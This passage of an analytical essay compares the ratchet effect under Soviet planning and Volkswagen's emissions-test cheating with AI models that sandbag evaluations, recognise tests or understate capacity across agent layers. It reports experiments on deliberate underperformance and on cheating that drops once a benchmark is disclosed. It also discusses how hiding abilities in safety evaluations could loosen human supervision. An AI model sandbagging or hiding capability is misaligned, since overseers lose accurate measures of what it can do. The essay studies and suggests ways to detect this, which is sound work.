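The incentive gets stronger over a longer period. Each year's output becomes the next year's target, so the bonuses over any number of years add up to the last year's output minus the first target. That total can never exceed 20, but full production takes 10 in effort every year. Over five years, a manager who always produces 120 ends up with −30, while one who waits until the fifth year to produce 120 ends up with 10.

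If the planner kept the target at 100 in both years, the manager would produce 120 twice and earn 20, and the planner would get 240 units instead of 220. But a planner who has seen the plant make 120 will be tempted to raise the target, and a manager who expects that will hold back. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this problem over two periods, with a planner who can't make a binding promise and doesn't know whether a firm is efficient. An efficient firm can make a surplus in the second period only if the planner still thinks it might be inefficient.

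The efficient firm therefore weighs the surplus it could make later against what it would lose now by producing as little as an inefficient firm. It always imitates the inefficient firm if the later surplus is large enough, never if the surplus is small enough, and some of the time in between. A higher first-period bonus usually makes imitation more expensive, so the planner may pay more than would be best if there were only one period. In the two-year example, the manager would produce 120 in the first year if that year's bonus and penalty were more than 1.5 per unit.

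### Soviet managers and their targets

For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants about how factories worked in the 1930s and 1940s. Managers facing tight targets and unreliable supplies had hoarded plant capacity, labour and stocks. The economist Evsei Liberman acknowledged in his Pravda newspaper article *Improve Economic Management and Planning* (1962) that enterprises' own calculations were usually far below their true potential. Planners set targets from the level already attained, which made things easy for enterprises that worked badly. Liberman wanted each branch of industry to have a profitability standard that stayed fixed for years, so that good work would not put an enterprise in difficulty the next year.

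The Marxist writer Tony Cliff quotes a Soviet account of a brick plant that had not held back. In 1954 it cut its baking cycle to 9.8 hours, compared with an industry average of 12.4, and its 1955 target was 9.7. It then had trouble getting raw materials and missed its plan for the first quarter. The authorities counted it among the laggards, although it was producing more per unit of equipment than plants that had met their targets.

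Rising targets don't always have this effect. *The Ratchet Effect*, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets went up after a good year but that managers then considered them easier to reach. This was especially true where long-term commitments were more credible, as the theory would suggest. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but they nearly disappeared with labour market competition. The pump firm's agents can't move to another employer, so their owners would have to rely on credible promises.

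### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Organizations can also use concealment to pass a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test but not on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

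Unlike the Soviet managers, who hid a strength, Volkswagen hid a weakness. Its cars did better in the emissions test than on the road, whereas an AI model that hides an ability does worse in the test than in use. In both cases, the test result poorly predicts performance in use. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on the road.

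### AI models that underperform

AI researchers use "sandbagging" to mean deliberately suppressing ability in an evaluation. Soviet managers did this, and so did the American factory workers whose restriction of output Stanley Mathewson (1931) and Donald Roy (1952) documented. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, nevertheless says that people don't typically do this.

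*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments on language models. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so although it clearly knew the answers, which mainly shows that it could follow an instruction. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. The second experiment is closer to the ratchet effect, because the model had something to gain later from a poor result now. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) gives a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational agent underperforms.

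More capable models may be better at hiding capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general knowledge test, then told the models to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily. But attempts to underperform can fail. On the coding tasks in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models reasoned that they should do badly but then wrote correct code.

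In all these experiments, the researchers either told the models to hide capability or gave them a reason to. CMS reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found no evidence of models doing this spontaneously as of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the finding may be out of date.

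Detecting sandbagging is difficult because a low score looks the same whatever its cause. Psychologists who examine people suspected of faking an impairment use questions with two possible answers. Someone who knows nothing will get about half right, and has only about a 3% chance of getting 40 or fewer out of 100. A much lower score suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform, but the models did not systematically avoid the right answers. Developers therefore can't assume a test designed for people will work on AI models.

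### Recognizing a test

There is much more evidence that models recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Models may also recognize some tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier using that activity would pick out the test more than 70% of the time.

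The 96% figure concerns only whether the models suspected a test, so it is not evidence that they hid any ability. To hide an ability, a model must have it, at least suspect a test, and perform worse because of that suspicion. Students who know they are taking an exam usually try harder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and others that found no fixed link between how well models notice tests, whether they act on what they notice, and how well they can control this.

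A stricter measure gives a lower figure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic had a judge model score audit transcripts by whether the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

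Results are mixed on whether models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering this awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models, and another in which adding or removing statements of awareness in models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

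Some of the disagreement may come from how the models interpret the purpose of a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better there. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

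An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern. peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns conduct rather than ability. A model that cheats less when it knows its behaviour is being measured resembles Volkswagen's cars more than the Soviet managers.

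### Three cautious layers

An organization can understate its capacity even if none of its agents underperforms. Suppose the pump firm can make 1,000 pumps a week and has added a scheduling agent to run the factory. The scheduling agent takes off 10% to allow for breakdowns and tells the finance agent 900. The finance agent takes off 10% for late deliveries and tells the reporting agent 810. Because the owners dislike missed targets, the reporting agent takes off another 10% and tells them 729.

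Each of the three layers reports 90% of the capacity reported to it, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the firm understates its capacity by about 27%. None of the agents intends to conceal anything, and each could defend its own allowance. If the owners checked each agent separately for errors of more than 10%, they would find none.

Experiments give some reason to expect losses of this kind. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models that had to work out rules and pass them on, and every one lost something in the handover. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared flat teams with teams in which a manager could send work back. Reports from both were the same length, but the managed teams used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts were no different from the flat teams' reports, so the extra caution came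 from revision. Hedging does not itself lower a number, but it could lead the next agent to write a lower one.

The example also depends on every layer erring in the same direction. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that the loss between agents is unpredictable in size and direction. If each layer were equally likely to add or subtract 10%, the reported capacity would be right on average, and the full 27% understatement would occur only one time in eight. Owners who punish missed targets but not low forecasts would push all three layers to understate.

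The owners could ask each agent to pass on the original figure along with its own allowance. They would then see 1,000 and could check whether two of the allowances covered the same breakdowns. This might not be enough if another agent has to use the figures, because *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can have trouble using even complete messages.

### Is the understatement a move?

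The three agents aren't acting for any later gain, so what they do together looks more like an accident than a move. A firm that buys a foundry by accident still owns a foundry, but spare capacity is useful only to someone who knows about it. If every agent plans production from the figure of 729, the spare machines stand idle and the firm gains nothing.

The case changes if the scheduling agent can use the other 271 pumps to fill a sudden order. The firm then has a reserve that its owners can't direct because they don't know it exists. Hiding the capacity doesn't add to it, but it keeps the owners from claiming it by setting a higher target. The understatement therefore lets the firm do more on its own while limiting what the owners can do with it.

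The owners could use the ratchet effect to test whether the firm is pursuing that reserve. They could promise that next year's target won't depend on this year's reported capacity, then rerun the firm. If it still reports 729, the cause is probably caution. If the figure rises towards 1,000, the firm was responding to the threat of a higher target. For the test to work, the agents would have to see the promise and believe it. Soviet managers had little reason to believe such a promise.

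Comparing what each agent heard with what it passed on would also help distinguish three agents that each take off 10% from one that takes off 27% while the others repeat what they hear. In the second case, the owners would have one agent to question, though it may have made a mistake.

Owners could also select for concealment without noticing if they try several versions of the firm and keep the one that most often beats its targets. A version that understates its capacity gets easier targets, so it is more likely to be kept than an equally productive version that reports accurately.

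### What each criterion implies

Under the repertoire criterion, deliberate concealment is familiar in one sense, because models can already underperform when given an instruction or a reason. How likely they are to do so unprompted is much less certain. In Simonton's terms, a model might have a low p, because it rarely reports a low capacity figure, and a high v, because it can explain exactly what reporting one would achieve.

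Repeated runs are also less informative here than for the foundry purchase. They can't show that a move is rare unless the agent behaves the same way in the test as at work, and an agent that is hiding capability may not. This makes records of real use, such as the ones Hsu and Arnesen compared with evaluations, especially valuable.

The causal chain is short, since the firm reports a low figure, the owners set a low target, and the firm keeps its reserve. The unrewarded stretch is one step in the two-year plant, where the manager gives up 10 in income in the first year. This is good evidence of foresight, as is refusing a profitable offer for the alloy. The three cautious agents' reports are no evidence of foresight because those agents give up nothing.

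The move doesn't cross domains either if the firm reports only to its owners. If the firm sent the low figure to a competition authority to look too small to worry about, it would be using regulation to protect its market position. That crossing would be new if the firm had never used such reports for that purpose before.

On the fourth view, the understatement is new only if the whole firm was unlikely to produce it. If all three agents take off 10% in nearly every run, then 729 is the firm's normal answer, even if it surprises the owners. It would still be new relative to a firm in which the scheduling agent reports directly to the owners, because that firm would report 900.

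### Does a new actor or a new target make it new?

Hiding capability is old and needs only a few steps within one field, so any novelty would have to come from who is doing it or what it is aimed at. The argument that an AI organization is a new kind of actor is not enough by itself, since it would also make the first steel order by an AI organization new.

The argument for novelty is stronger if the actor changes how the move works. An inspector inside a Soviet factory could count its machines, but an evaluator can learn what a model can do mainly by getting it to perform. Each Soviet manager also had to decide to hoard, whereas one model's tendency to underperform could affect a thousand firms at once through its copies. These differences could make concealment harder to detect and more damaging. They change the scale of the move and the difficulty of checking it, but the move is the same,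 just as buying every foundry in the country would still be a series of ordinary purchases.

The other argument for novelty is that the deception has a different target. A Soviet manager wanted an easier plan, and Volkswagen wanted permission to sell its cars. A model that hid its abilities in a safety evaluation could influence how closely people supervise it. That would make many later moves easier, so the gain in power could be much larger than that from a reserve of pumps. Yet people sometimes fail tests on purpose to change how others treat them, which is why psychologists have tests for feigned impairment. Under patent law, using the same trick on a different evaluator would count as a predictable use of a known element.

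An organization could come closer to something new if its ability lay in how its agents work together. An evaluator who tested the members of Shen and colleagues' Opus 4.1 consultancies one at a time would have underestimated what they could do for a business together, even if every member had done its best. This gap in the evaluation would become concealment only if the organization preserved it because it led to looser supervision. Even then, there is a human parallel in companies that split themselves up to stay below a legal size limit. Regulators respond by counting the parts together, and an evaluator could likewise test the whole organization as well as its members.
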